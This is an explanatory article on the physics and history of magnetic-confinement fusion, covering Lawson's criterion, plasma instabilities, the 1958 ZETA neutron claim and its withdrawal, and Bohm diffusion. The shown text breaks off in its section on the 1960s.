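# Plasma instabilities, confinement surprises and the slipping forecasts of fusion power

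## What a fusion reactor needs and why size matters

Fusion power is a proposed way of making electricity from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones. The sun shines by fusion, and hydrogen bombs release fusion energy all at once. A power plant would have to run the reaction steadily inside a vessel and produce much more energy than it used to keep the fuel hot. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had secret programmes working towards such a plant by the early 1950s. No plant sells fusion electricity yet, and physicists' forecast dates for the first one have slipped repeatedly.

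Some of the delay in fusion power comes from money and politics, and some from the behavior of the fuel. At fusion temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged ions and electrons. Plasmas in larger or hotter machines have repeatedly leaked heat or broken up in ways that researchers had not seen in smaller machines.

### The fuel and its temperature

The easiest fusion reaction to run joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. The neutron has no charge, so it passes straight through any magnetic field and escapes. A reactor would catch it in a surrounding "blanket", which turns its energy into heat and uses it to make tritium from lithium, since tritium has no natural source. Mills (1962), in *Four Lectures on Fusion Power*, put the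 thickness of this blanket at close to one metre, which rules out a very small reactor. The helium nucleus is charged, so a magnetic field can keep it inside, where it heats the rest of the fuel. About a fifth of the fusion energy can therefore go towards keeping the plasma hot.

Nuclei repel one another, and they fuse only if they collide very fast. Firing a beam of deuterium at a solid target produces some fusion, but it can never release as much energy as the beam carries, because deflections slow nearly all the nuclei before they can fuse. Heating the whole fuel avoids this, because a nucleus deflected without fusing keeps its energy or passes it to a neighbour, and can collide again. Physicists quote plasma temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 10 keV is a little over 100 million degrees. According to *Stability and Transport Processes in Tokamak Plasmas* (Callen, Carreras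 and Stambaugh, 1992), fusion at that temperature is about 1 per cent as probable as a deflection, which is enough for this approach to work.

The plasma must also be above a minimum temperature. Its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past ions, and these carry energy away. Both this loss and the heating by helium nuclei grow as the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on the temperature. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) calculates that below 4.3 keV the X-ray loss exceeds the heating, however well the plasma holds its heat.

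### Lawson's power balance

In 1955 John Lawson, a young engineer in the British programme, worked out what a reactor would need besides a high temperature. His colleagues were optimistic, and he wanted to check for himself whether they were right, according to *Lawson's magic formula*, published by ITER, the international project building a very large fusion machine in France. He imagined heating a plasma instantly and holding it hot for a time τ. The energy spent on heating is proportional to the density n, while the energy from fusion is proportional to n²τ, so their ratio depends only on the temperature and the product nτ. Lawson assumed that a third of the total energy released could be recovered as useful power, which means that fusion must produce at least twice the energy put in before a machine can power itself. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984)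 gives his minimum nτ as 6×10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre, or 6×10¹⁹ per cubic metre.

The modern version replaces the length of the pulse with the energy confinement time: the energy stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. The symbol τ has that meaning from here on. A plasma with equal parts of deuterium and tritium stores 3nT of heat per cubic metre. If the heating by helium nuclei is to replace the leak,

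(n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × 3.5 MeV ≥ 3nT/τ

where ⟨σv⟩ is the reactivity, a measured quantity that depends on temperature and sets how often the nuclei fuse. One n cancels, which leaves a condition on nτ. At 10 keV the reactivity is about 1.1×10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so nτ must reach about 3×10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre, and the X-ray losses raise that a little. At a density of 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, the plasma must keep its heat for between three and four seconds.

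A plasma that meets this condition has ignited and needs no outside heating, but a reactor could be useful without igniting. Performance is usually measured by the gain Q, the fusion power released divided by the heating power put in. Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) say they think a power plant with magnetic confinement would probably need a Q of about 20. The highest Q in a magnetic machine is still 0.64, which the Joint European Torus (JET) reached in 1997. The American National Ignition Facility, which crushes fuel pellets with lasers and uses no magnetic confinement, had reached 4.13 by April 2025, according to the same paper.

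Plasma pressure limits how far a designer can make up for poor confinement by adding fuel. The pressure is proportional to nT, the product of density and temperature. At 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre and 10 keV, it is already about 3 per cent of the energy density of a 5-tesla magnetic field, and Callen and colleagues give roughly the same figure as the stable limit for the nearly circular plasmas of the early 1980s. Better plasma shapes have raised the limit but not removed it. Because nT is capped, the confinement time, τ, has to make up the rest, so physicists usually quote the triple product, nTτ. Ignition takes at least 2.9×10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at 14 keV, and Q = 1 takes 4.6×10²⁰.

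In the triple product, density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature can't substitute for either. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 paper gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment that compresses a magnetised plasma. Its triple product passed 10²¹, which looks like breakeven on a chart, but its ions were at only 2.6 keV, a temperature at which little fusion happens.

Gain also becomes very sensitive to confinement as a plasma approaches ignition. *Intro to Turbulence & Transport in Fusion* (Hammett, 2015) gives the gain as Q = X/(1 − X/5), where X is proportional to the triple product and ignition occurs at X = 5. A machine designed for Q = 10 needs X = 3.3. If its confinement time is a third shorter than forecast and everything else is unchanged, Q falls to 4.

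### Holding a plasma with a magnetic field

Any solid wall that touched a 10 keV plasma would cool and contaminate it. Hammett estimates that an unconfined deuterium nucleus at 15 keV would cross JET in about a microsecond. A magnetic field bends a charged particle's path into a circle. At 5 tesla, the ions' circles are under 4 millimetres in radius, while the plasma is a metre or more across.

However, the field does not stop particles from moving along it. Each particle travels in a spiral, and in a straight tube the ions, moving at about a million metres per second, escape from the ends in microseconds. Making the field stronger at the two ends reflects many of them, and American and Soviet groups both built "mirror" machines that used this method. But particles moving nearly straight along the field still get through, and collisions and instabilities (small disturbances that amplify themselves)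 keep deflecting others onto those paths.

Joining the ends into a ring removes them but creates a new problem. The coils are closer together on the inside of the ring, so the field there is stronger and bends the particles more tightly, and their circles no longer quite close. Ions drift downwards and electrons upwards, or the reverse, and the separated charges set up an electric field that pushes the whole plasma outwards. Hammett (2013) notes that this happens before the particles have gone once round the ring.

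The solution is to twist the field so that each field line winds round the tube like the stripe on a barber's pole. A particle following such a line passes through both the upper and lower halves of the tube. An upward drift carries it away from the centre in the upper half and back towards the centre in the lower half, and over a few circuits these movements cancel.

Three machines with different ways of arranging the magnetic field dominate the history. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) traces each to a different country. In a pinch, the British line, a large electric current flows through the plasma and the current's own magnetic field squeezes the plasma. The stellarator, invented by the Princeton astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer, needs no current in the plasma. The shape of the outside coils twists the field,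 though Spitzer's first version did this by bending the whole tube into a figure of eight. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm began the Soviet line, the tokamak. It combines a strong field from outside coils, running the long way round the ring, with a current in the plasma whose field runs the short way round. Together, the two fields give the twist.

The tokamak's current also heats the plasma, but it supplies energy to instabilities, and the transformer that drives it cannot push current in one direction forever. Bell (2012), in *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Research*, recalls that Western physicists raised both objections when they first heard of the tokamak, since a stellarator could in principle run continuously.

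### Why a bigger plasma should hold its heat longer

Even in a perfect twisted magnetic field, particles leak out through collisions. When two particles collide, the circle each was following jumps sideways by roughly its own radius. Sakharov's idea of magnetic insulation relied on this jump being small. The jumps go in random directions, so a particle's typical distance from where it started grows only as the square root of the number of jumps. It needs about 10,000 jumps to get 100 jump lengths away.

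Physicists sum up the walk in a diffusion coefficient D, the step length squared divided by the time between steps. To cross a plasma of radius a, a particle needs (a/step)² steps, so

τ ≈ a²/D

Doubling the radius should make the plasma last four times as long if D stays the same. In classical diffusion, where collisions alone cause the leak, doubling the magnetic field has the same effect, because it halves the size of the circles the particles move in and cuts D to a quarter. Heating the plasma also lowers D slightly, because hotter particles move in larger circles but collide much less often.

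For a reactor plasma with a radius of 1 metre, a field of 5 tesla, a temperature of 10 keV and a density of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, standard collision formulas give these figures:

| What leaks | Collisions responsible | Step | Time between steps | D (m²/s) | a²/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | Electrons with ions | 0.05 mm | 0.2 ms | 1.3×10⁻⁵ | about 22 hours |
| Heat | Ions with ions | 3 mm | 16 ms | 6×10⁻⁴ | about half an hour |

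Particles and heat escape differently because two ions that collide shift in opposite directions, which lets heat pass outwards but leaves the number of ions at each radius unchanged. Particles escape only when electrons and ions collide with each other, and each step is then the size of the electron's tiny circular orbit.

These are rough estimates. Correcting for ion pressure and the shape of a cylinder reduces the particle confinement time to about two hours, while the formula in Mills's lectures gives five and a half hours for the same plasma. Mills spoke only of "several minutes" at reactor conditions, but the formula gives shorter times for a thinner plasma or one at higher pressure. Similar corrections reduce the heat confinement time to a few minutes. A reactor needs three or four seconds, so classical theory predicts heat confinement dozens of times longer than necessary and particle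 confinement about two thousand times longer.

The early reactor designs assumed that margin. Spitzer considered a straight deuterium-tritium plasma half a metre in radius at 100 million degrees. According to Stix (1998), in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, he calculated that each centimetre of its length would generate 37,000 watts and lose 530 watts to classical diffusion and 510 to X-rays. On those figures, diffusion about thirteen times as fast as the classical rate would have used up all the heating that the helium nuclei could supply. Sakharov's 1951 reactor design, meant to make material for bombs, also assumed classical losses. It was a ring 12 metres in radius with a plasma 2 metres in radius. Shafranov and colleagues add that the calculation left out the curvature of the ring.

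If the true D is larger, the reactor must be larger too. A plasma 1 metre in radius can hold its heat for three and a half seconds if D is no more than about 0.3 square metres per second. If D is ten times that, the same confinement time requires a radius about three times as large and, in a machine of the same proportions, about thirty times the volume. At the same density and temperature, fusion power also rises thirtyfold, so a plant meant to deliver one gigawatt would produce about thirty. Mills recognized in 1962 that any working fusion reactor could be made economical by building it big enough, but that its output might then exceed any foreseeable market. Under Bohm diffusion, the much faster leak that many early machines showed, the plasma in the table would last only milliseconds.

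The cost of a modern tokamak depends just as strongly on confinement. Hammett uses the standard formula for confinement in H-mode, the better-confined of the two states of a strongly heated tokamak, and finds that at a fixed gain the capital cost falls as nearly the fifth power of any improvement in confinement over the formula. With the same field, a machine whose plasma holds heat 20 per cent better than the formula predicts would cost less than half as much, while one whose plasma holds heat 20 per cent worse would cost nearly three times as much.

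A date for fusion power is largely a guess about how big a machine must be and how long it will take to pay for and build, so it depends on an assumption about D. It also assumes that D will be no worse in a large, hot plasma than in the small, fairly cool one where it was measured. Mills told the Princeton students that few devices had come anywhere near the classical rate and that physicists generally did not expect to reach it, but also that a fusion plant "may be available in the seventies".

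## The first machines and the 1958 disclosures, 1951–1961

The first designers of fusion machines expected the plasma to stay still in its magnetic field and leak out only through collisions. George Paget Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, had such a design on paper by early 1946. He planned to fill a ring-shaped coil with deuterium and heat it to 100 keV within a few minutes. According to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (1993), Rudolf Peierls, a theorist at Birmingham, soon pointed out that the electrons would drift in a way that cancelled the coil's field over most of the tube. Thomson switched to a pinch. In his patent application that May, he described a ring 3 metres across that would hold its plasma for several minutes, and a year later he claimed 9,000 kilowatts of output for 1,900 kilowatts of input.

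In the same month as the patent, Peierls also asked Thomson whether electrons might leak out much faster than simple theory predicted, and mentioned that Mark Oliphant and Harrie Massey thought so. Massey had worked during the war in the same team as David Bohm, after whom Bohm diffusion is named. In 1948 Herbert Skinner, head of general physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, reviewed the subject and raised the danger that oscillations would destroy the plasma. He thought it "useless to do much further planning" until someone had resolved that question. A Harwell theorist was already working on it, but nobody could settle it by calculation, and the experimenters went ahead.

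The pinch appealed to them because the current that squeezed the gas also heated it. The squeeze balances the plasma's own pressure when

T = μ₀I²/(16πN)

where I is the current, N is the number of ions in each metre of the column, μ₀ is the magnetic constant and T is the temperature in joules, the same for ions and electrons. Doubling the current quadruples the temperature. A tube 10 centimetres in radius, filled with 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, contains about 3×10¹⁸ ions per metre of length. A current of 200,000 amperes would hold them at 2 keV, and 450,000 amperes would hold them at 10 keV. Engineers could already supply currents of that size in short pulses.

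Small experiments encouraged this view. In 1949 Peter Thonemann, an Australian working at Oxford, drove up to 2,000 amperes round a copper ring filled with argon. Through glass windows he saw a bright, narrow channel in the centre of the tube that appeared perfectly stable. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, came to look at it and seems to have been impressed. Thonemann and his colleague W. T. Cowhig calculated that fusion in deuterium should become detectable at 200,000 amperes if no instabilities arose. They were extrapolating by a factor of a hundred in current, and from cool argon to hot deuterium.

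The Soviet programme began with a different machine but also turned mainly to pinches. In May 1951 Stalin approved work on the ring that Sakharov and Tamm had proposed. The full-size version was designed to run at 100 keV, produce 880 megawatts and make up to 100 grams of tritium a day. Shafranov and colleagues trace the early confidence to progress on the hydrogen bomb, which led people to expect a reactor just as quickly. Sakharov's ring needed a current in the plasma to twist its field, and according to the pinch formula a current alone should confine the plasma. Most of the laboratory therefore dropped the outside coils and built plain pinches, while a small group under Igor Golovin and Natan Yavlinskii kept to the original idea.

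Ellis (1958), an experimental physicist who had worked on the stellarators of Spitzer's group at Princeton, described them for the university's alumni magazine in *Lyman Spitzer Jr.'s Stellarator*. Model A, from 1952, could run as a plain ring or a figure of eight, and the figure of eight did better, as the theorists had expected. The B-1 stellarator of 1954 heated plasma to several hundred thousand degrees by passing a current through it. This kind of heating fades near a million degrees because hot plasma conducts electricity too well, so the group planned to go further with "magnetic pumping", rapidly squeezing and releasing the field. The theorists calculated that pumping would bring the plasma to ignition, but Ellis mentioned that they had left out any effects of the particles acting together because they knew too little about them.

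### How a pinch breaks up

On 4 July 1952 counters beside a Soviet pinch registered neutrons, which deuterium gives off when it fuses. Lev Artsimovich, who led the programme, insisted on thorough checks, and the excitement died. The temperature was not rising with the current as it should have, because the plasma column kept breaking up.

A pinch can break up in two ways. In the first, the column becomes slightly narrower at one point. The same current still flows through this neck, so the magnetic field at its surface rises in inverse proportion to the radius. Magnetic pressure is proportional to the square of the field, so a 10 per cent smaller radius raises the pressure by about 23 per cent. The plasma in the neck can escape lengthwise into the wider parts on either side, so it cannot build up enough pressure to resist. The neck keeps narrowing until it cuts the column. Physicists call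 this the sausage instability because the column comes to resemble a string of sausages.

The kink instability starts from a slight bend in the plasma column. The current's magnetic field forms rings around the column, and at a bend the rings crowd together on the inner side and spread apart on the outer side. The field presses harder where the rings are crowded, which sharpens the bend, and the plasma soon hits the wall.

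Both instabilities grow in roughly the time an ion takes to cross the column. A deuterium ion at 100 eV moves at about 100 kilometres per second and crosses 5 centimetres in half a microsecond.

Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild of Princeton published the theory of the kink in 1954. They treated the plasma as a perfectly conducting fluid with a sharp edge, displaced the edge slightly, and worked out whether the forces would undo the displacement or enlarge it. In a pinch held only by the magnetic field of its own current, a bend grew exponentially. A pinch of any size would break up in this way, though a larger one would do so somewhat more slowly.

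The sausage instability also explains the misleading neutrons. When a neck closes, it interrupts a large current almost at once, and the changing magnetic field creates a high voltage along the column, much as opening a switch in a circuit with a big coil makes a spark. The voltage accelerates some deuterons to high energy, and these fuse when they hit slower ones. Physicists at the University of California found that their pinches gave off many orders of magnitude more neutrons than they had calculated. They measured the neutrons' energies and concluded that the source was a stream of about 10¹⁴ fast deuterons per pulse, moving along the tube. Such a stream cannot produce net power, for the same reason that a beam fired at a solid target cannot.

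A second magnetic field, running lengthwise inside the plasma, makes the column stiffer. When a neck forms, it compresses this trapped field, whose pressure rises as the inverse fourth power of the radius, while the pressure of the current's field rises only as the inverse square. The sausage instability stops if

B_z² > B_θ²/2

where B_z is the trapped field and B_θ is the current's field at the surface. The trapped field also resists kinks, because bending the column stretches the field lines and they pull back like elastic cords. A long, gentle bend hardly stretches them, though, so the remaining danger comes from long kinks. Against these the designers used a thick metal wall. As the plasma approaches the metal it induces currents there, and the fields repel. Thonemann and Robert Carruthers had measured the repulsion at Harwell by putting a piece of copper sheet next to a quartz ring.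 A British physicist, Roy Bickerton, proposed stabilising the pinch with a magnetic field in 1955, and Harwell designed its next machine, ZETA, around the idea.

### Fields that curve the wrong way

Mirror machines and stellarators can hold a plasma without any current in it, so their designers could hope to avoid both the sausage and the kink. But Kruskal and Schwarzschild had also considered a plasma held up against gravity by a horizontal magnetic field, which behaves like water lying on top of oil. Any boundary ripple whose crests run along the field lines grows as exp(t√(gk)), where t is time, g is the strength of gravity and k is 2π divided by the ripple's wavelength.

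Gravity is far too weak to matter in a fusion machine, but a particle following a curved field line feels a centrifugal force that has the same effect. Where the field lines bulge away from the plasma, this force points out of the plasma and makes ions and electrons drift in opposite directions along the surface. If the surface has a ripple, positive charge collects on one side of each crest and negative charge on the other. The resulting electric field, together with the magnetic field, pushes the crests outwards and the troughs inwards. The ripples run along the field lines like the flutes on a Greek column, so they do not bend the lines, and the tension that resists a kink does not resist them. Physicists call this the interchange instability, because tongues of plasma change places with tongues of empty field, or the flute instability, after the shape of the ripples.

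Edward Teller, who had led early American work on the hydrogen bomb, put the objection to his colleagues at a secret meeting in 1954. He compared the field lines to stretched rubber bands wrapped round the plasma, which would tend to slip inwards between one another and let the plasma out. A more exact version compares the room available inside tubes of field that carry the same magnetic flux. A tube's volume per unit of flux is

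V = ∫ dl/B

added up along the field line. A plasma at low pressure can release energy by expanding, so its edge is unstable if V increases outwards. In a plain pinch each field line is a circle of length 2πr, and the field outside the column falls as 1/r, so V grows as r². A tube at twice the radius has four times the room. In a simple mirror machine the lines bow outwards in the middle, and V again increases with distance from the axis.

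The argument applied to nearly every machine then planned. Soviet theorists concluded that any magnetic field enclosing the plasma must curve the wrong way in some stretches, where plasma could leak out. Shafranov and colleagues write that more than five years of "profound pessimism" began in Moscow at this time. The Princeton group's answer was to wind extra conductors in a corkscrew round the stellarator's tube. These twist the field by different amounts at different depths, so a flute lined up with one layer of field lines cuts across the next layer and has to bend it.

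### The limit on the current

Kruskal in Princeton and Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow separately worked out how much current a ring-shaped plasma can carry before it kinks, when it also has a strong field from outside coils. The most dangerous kink in a ring is a corkscrew that makes one turn in the whole circumference, because a long corkscrew stretches the field lines least. If the field lines themselves wind more slowly than this, the corkscrew must bend them, and their tension returns the plasma to its place. The column is safe from this kink as long as a field line, in one trip the long way round, makes less than one full turn the short way round. For a ring of radius R, with a plasma of radius a and an outside field B, the condition is

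I < 2πa²B/(μ₀R)

This is the Kruskal–Shafranov limit. ZETA, with a ring radius of 1.5 metres and a tube radius of 0.5 metres, would have needed an outside field of at least 0.24 tesla to carry 200,000 amperes within the limit, three times the strength of the current's own field at the plasma's edge. Its designers used a much weaker field and relied on the metal wall to suppress kinks. Golovin and Yavlinskii's group stayed within the limit, so it had to build powerful coils and had less current to heat the plasma.

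### Public forecasts and secret results

Kruskal and Schwarzschild had published their theory, but the programmes kept most of their experimental results secret, so outsiders had little basis for judging fusion's prospects. In July 1955 *Time* magazine reported rumours that a fusion reactor might arrive so soon that some American power companies feared for the uranium plants they were about to build.

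The next month, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. He predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" and expected it "within the next two decades", which meant by 1975. *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008), an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints the passage. Bhabha reasoned that no known scientific fact ruled out controlled fusion, and that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi first ran a uranium reactor. The first ground shows only that nobody had proved fusion impossible. The comparison with uranium was poor, because a chain reaction in uranium works at room temperature and does not require confining a plasma.

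Insiders could be even more hopeful. Richard Post, who worked on mirror machines at the Livermore laboratory in California, made much of the physics public in *Controlled fusion research* (1956), a long review that a Soviet journal translated the following year. He wrote that many of the physicists working on fusion in the United States firmly believed they would master all its scientific and technical problems, perhaps within the next few years. By then they knew of the kink theory and Teller's objection, but they seem to have regarded instabilities as faults that a better field design would cure.

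In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic programme, came to Britain with Nikita Khrushchev and gave a lecture at Harwell on the Soviet pinch experiments. He described the neutrons the experiments had produced and explained why Artsimovich's group did not believe they came from a hot plasma. The Harwell physicists were then building ZETA.

### ZETA

When ZETA started up in the summer of 1957, it was by far the largest fusion machine in the world. Its plasmas lasted more than a millisecond, whereas those in earlier pinches had rarely lasted more than a few microseconds. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), neutrons appeared on the evening of 30 August, after the operators switched from ordinary hydrogen to deuterium and raised the current to 200,000 amperes. They estimated the temperature at about five million degrees.

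Rumours reached the newspapers that autumn, and on 24 January 1958 about 400 journalists came to Harwell for a press conference. Cockcroft said that the neutrons appeared in about the numbers expected from a hot plasma, but that nobody had definitely proved they came from one. When reporters pressed him for a figure, he said he was "90 percent certain". The next morning the *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!", and the *Daily Mail* wrote of unlimited fuel for millions of years. *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy* (Thonemann, Butt and colleagues, 1958) set out the results in *Nature*. The journal's editorial congratulated everyone concerned on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", as the biographer Brian Austin records. Four days after the press conference, according to the parliamentary record Hansard (1958), a member of parliament asked the government for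 a plain account of the "successful experiment".

Spitzer expressed doubts in the same issue of *Nature*. He wrote that the reported temperature did not agree with theory and that "some unknown mechanism would appear to be involved". The current in a pinch heats the electrons, which then slowly heat the ions through collisions, and ZETA's ions seemed too hot for the time they had had to warm up. Artsimovich, who had been through the same episode in 1952, expressed his doubts more bluntly.

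The agreement between the number of neutrons and the estimated temperature was weak evidence, because almost no deuterium fuses at five million degrees. By the standard formulas, if one deuteron in 200,000 were moving at 20 keV, these few would produce as many neutrons as all the others together. Instabilities could therefore match the neutron output of a thermonuclear reaction by accelerating only a tiny fraction of the plasma.

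The neutrons' energy gave a better test than their number. In a hot plasma the deuterons move in all directions, so neutrons have about the same average energy, 2.45 MeV, whichever way they leave. But if a stream of fast deuterons travels round the ring and strikes slow ones, the neutrons that leave in the direction of the stream have more energy than those that leave backwards, about 2.6 MeV against 2.3 MeV for a stream at 20 keV. Three Harwell physicists, Basil Rose, A. E. Taylor and E. Wood, measured the neutrons' energies along the direction of the current, then reversed the current and measured again. The energies changed, so a stream of fast deuterons was responsible for the neutrons. In *Measurement of the Energy Spectrum of Protons Emitted from the Fusion Reaction*, Jones, Barnard and Hunt (1958) reported the energies of the protons that deuterium fusion also produces, measured in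 Sceptre III, another British pinch.

Harwell withdrew the claim less than four months after the press conference. Basil Schonland, a senior figure there, announced that the neutrons had not come from deuterium at a uniform high temperature, and TIME wrote that controlled fusion "may be farther away than had been hoped". Physicists used ZETA for another ten years and learned a good deal about plasmas from it, but among the public and politicians the episode became the best-known failure in fusion research.

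The physicists at Harwell had built ZETA to suppress the known instabilities. Its plasma lasted a thousand times longer than before, and they took this as a sign that the design had worked, but it had worked only in part. Large kinks no longer threw the whole plasma column at the wall, but smaller disturbances that were harder to see continued inside it.

### Geneva, September 1958

Britain and the United States ended the secrecy of their fusion programmes at the second Geneva conference, which opened on 1 September 1958 with about 5,000 delegates. Physicists from eleven countries submitted 109 papers on fusion, 65 of them American and 14 Soviet. The Americans spent $4.5 million on their exhibit and brought four real fusion machines. Rivals who had worked apart for seven years found they had tried similar machines, invented similar instruments and run into the same trouble.

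Reports from Harwell and the nearby Aldermaston laboratory showed that a pinch stabilised with a weak field was still unstable. The Soviet programme had been stuck for years at temperatures of 10 to 30 eV, a few hundred thousand degrees at most. Its first tokamak-like machine, from 1955, had a ceramic chamber, whose walls evaporated so badly that silicon appeared in the plasma's spectrum.

Princeton's stellarators drew the most attention at the conference, but they too had trouble holding plasma. B-1, rebuilt in 1956 with a much better vacuum system, could hold a cool, quiet plasma for as long as ten milliseconds. While the heating current was running, however, an average particle stayed for only a few tenths of a millisecond. Ellis blamed "cooperative phenomena", effects of many particles acting together. B-3, a stronger machine, gave the same result. Magnetic pumping had produced little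 heat in B-2 because the plasma escaped much sooner than the theory of the method had assumed.

The Americans planned to overcome the leak with a bigger machine. Ellis expected that a wider plasma would "almost certainly" last longer despite the cooperative phenomena. Princeton was already building the $34 million Model C stellarator, which was due to start operating in September 1959 and to have its full heating equipment a year later. Ellis wrote that physicists expected to demonstrate controlled thermonuclear reactions "unequivocally" with Model C, but that this would be a first step, with a working power station many years and several machines further on. The forecast was based on the rule that confinement improves with size, which holds if the leak stays the same. Nobody at Princeton yet knew what caused the leak, so they could not predict how it would behave in a larger or hotter plasma.

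Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who chaired the session on diffusion, compared the subject to locking a door only to find the plasma going out of the window. Artsimovich, who presented the Soviet work, told the delegates that the separate investigations had not brought anyone very much nearer to the goal. He thought the end of secrecy was more important than any of those investigations. An IAEA official wrote privately that month that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the existing approaches worked at all.

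The forecasts from Geneva were longer than Bhabha's and more conditional. Thonemann thought it would take ten years to learn whether light elements could generate electricity at all and, if they could, ten more to learn whether it would pay. Cockcroft agreed in summing up the conference, but neither man promised a power station by 1978.

Teller's estimate was the longest. He thought controlled fusion could be done, but he did not believe that "in this century it will be a thing of practical importance". He allowed that he might prove much too conservative within ten years. He was right, although his main published reason had little to do with plasma instabilities. He argued that neutrons and gamma rays would damage a reactor's materials, and that this and other engineering difficulties would make its energy very expensive. He was less definite about the plasma and expected surprises. He compared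 fusion in 1958 with flying a hundred years earlier, when nobody understood turbulent air, and said that "we are not even clever enough, I believe, to recognise the surprise".

Eduard Hintz, who drove to Geneva from Aachen as a young researcher, later told the IAEA how scientists came to give dates for fusion power. Journalists would not accept "we don't know" as an answer, so fusion scientists told them "20 years or more", a period so long that nobody could say what would happen in it. Looking back, Hintz thought it might have been a mistake to give any figure, since at the time they could not even say which type of machine was best.

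### Salzburg, September 1961

Three years later the IAEA held its own fusion conference in Salzburg, with more than 250 papers. Artsimovich gave the closing talk, which he published as *Present State of Research in Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions* (1962). He said the field had taken only "the first relatively small step" and was still approaching the main barrier. Nobody had kept a dense plasma at an appreciably high temperature for longer than some hundreds of microseconds. A reactor plasma at ordinary magnetic-confinement densities needs three or four seconds, about ten thousand times as long.

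Artsimovich saw little hope for the straight pinch. Many laboratories had moved on to the theta pinch, in which a rapidly rising field from an outside coil crushes the plasma. Salzburg had 20 papers on it, compared with two or three at Geneva. American theta pinches had reached about 1 keV at 10²² particles per cubic metre, but only for several microseconds, which made the product of density and time thousands of times too small for a reactor. The plasma was also unstable, and Artsimovich compared its shape in high-speed photographs to an ink blot, or a relaxed octopus with a hole in the middle. He said an average discharge produced fewer neutrons than Austria had citizens.

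He thought ZETA and similar machines would soon yield nothing new. In all three of the large ones, the ions had more energy than the electrons, an oddity that had troubled Spitzer. After three more years of work, the origin of the fast ions was still unclear.

A Moscow mirror machine gave a more encouraging result. Its plasma had the flute instability, as Teller's argument implied, and lasted only about 100 microseconds. But that was about a hundred times longer than a rough estimate from the theory, which ignored the walls and assumed that the ripples would keep growing at their initial rate. In another Moscow experiment, extra conductors along the sides of a mirror machine made fast particles last about ten times longer, though Artsimovich called this result very preliminary. Cusp machines, whose field lines curve towards the plasma everywhere, should not have had the instability. But plasma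 leaked through the gaps between their coils, and they kept even a fairly cold plasma for only tens of microseconds.

In tokamaks, and in stellarators with a heating current, the visible signs of violent instability disappeared once the external magnetic field was strong enough compared with the current's own field, consistent with the Kruskal–Shafranov limit. The plasma still escaped far faster than collisions could explain, at close to the Bohm rate, and nobody knew why. Artsimovich did not accept that all magnetically confined plasmas must leak like this, and suspected that the heating current was the cause.

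He acknowledged that theorists kept discovering new instabilities but had not proved that any one of them was universal, and that in practice their work served as general advice to be careful. He expected that strong magnetic fields would eventually hold a hot, roughly stable plasma if its pressure was small compared with that of the field, though he admitted that he could not prove it. He warned that this was only the first barrier and that others might become apparent as temperatures rose. For example, electric fluctuations of no more than 10 volts per centimetre could limit the lifetime of fast particles to a few milliseconds.

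He told the conference that the early predictions had assumed the doors to very high temperatures would open at the physicists' first strong knock. He compared this with a sinner's hope of reaching heaven without passing through purgatory. He had hardly any doubt that somebody would eventually solve the problem, but he offered no date: "The only unknown is the length of our stay in purgatory." He said physicists would need an ideal vacuum technology, magnetic fields of precisely known shape, and properly programmed electrical circuits to get out.

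## Bohm diffusion and the stalled 1960s

At Salzburg in 1961, physicists could not explain why plasma escaped so fast from tokamaks and stellarators, but they had a formula that roughly matched the speed. David Bohm, an American theorist, had worked it out at Berkeley during the Second World War, when his team was helping to separate uranium isotopes for the atomic bomb. The separators drew their ions from an electric arc that ran along a magnetic field. The plasma in the arc spread sideways much faster than collisions between electrons and ions could explain. Bohm suspected that fluctuating electric fields were pushing the particles across, and he gave the diffusion coefficient as

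D = kT/(16eB)

where kT is the electron temperature expressed as an energy, e is the charge of an electron and B is the magnetic field. The 16 came from measurements and not from theory, and Bohm thought it might be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The leak in the arcs probably had a different cause. In 1955 the physicist Albert Simon pointed out that the arcs ended on conducting walls, so plasma could escape without fluctuating fields. Ions could cross the magnetic field by colliding with neutral gas while electrons flowed along it to the metal, which carried the current that kept the charges in balance. Simon's explanation could not account for losses in ring-shaped machines, which have no end walls, but Bohm's formula still fitted those losses.

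### What the formula implied for a reactor

In December 1967, Ohkawa and Rostoker gave a short derivation of the Bohm scaling in *Plasma Confinement In the Toroidal Multipole*. If turbulence makes the voltage inside a plasma fluctuate by about kT/e, the electric field across an eddy of width λ is about kT/(eλ). Crossed electric and magnetic fields make particles drift at a speed of E/B, which here is about kT/(eBλ). The diffusion coefficient D is roughly this speed times the eddy's width, so λ cancels and D is about kT/(eB) for eddies of any size. The derivation gives the right dependence on temperature and field but not the factor of 1/16 in Bohm's formula.

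This dependence is much worse for a reactor than the classical one:

| Change to the plasma | Classical leak | Bohm leak |
|---|---|---|
| Double the magnetic field | Falls to a quarter | Falls to a half |
| Double the temperature | Falls by about 30 per cent | Doubles |
| Double the density | Doubles | Stays the same |

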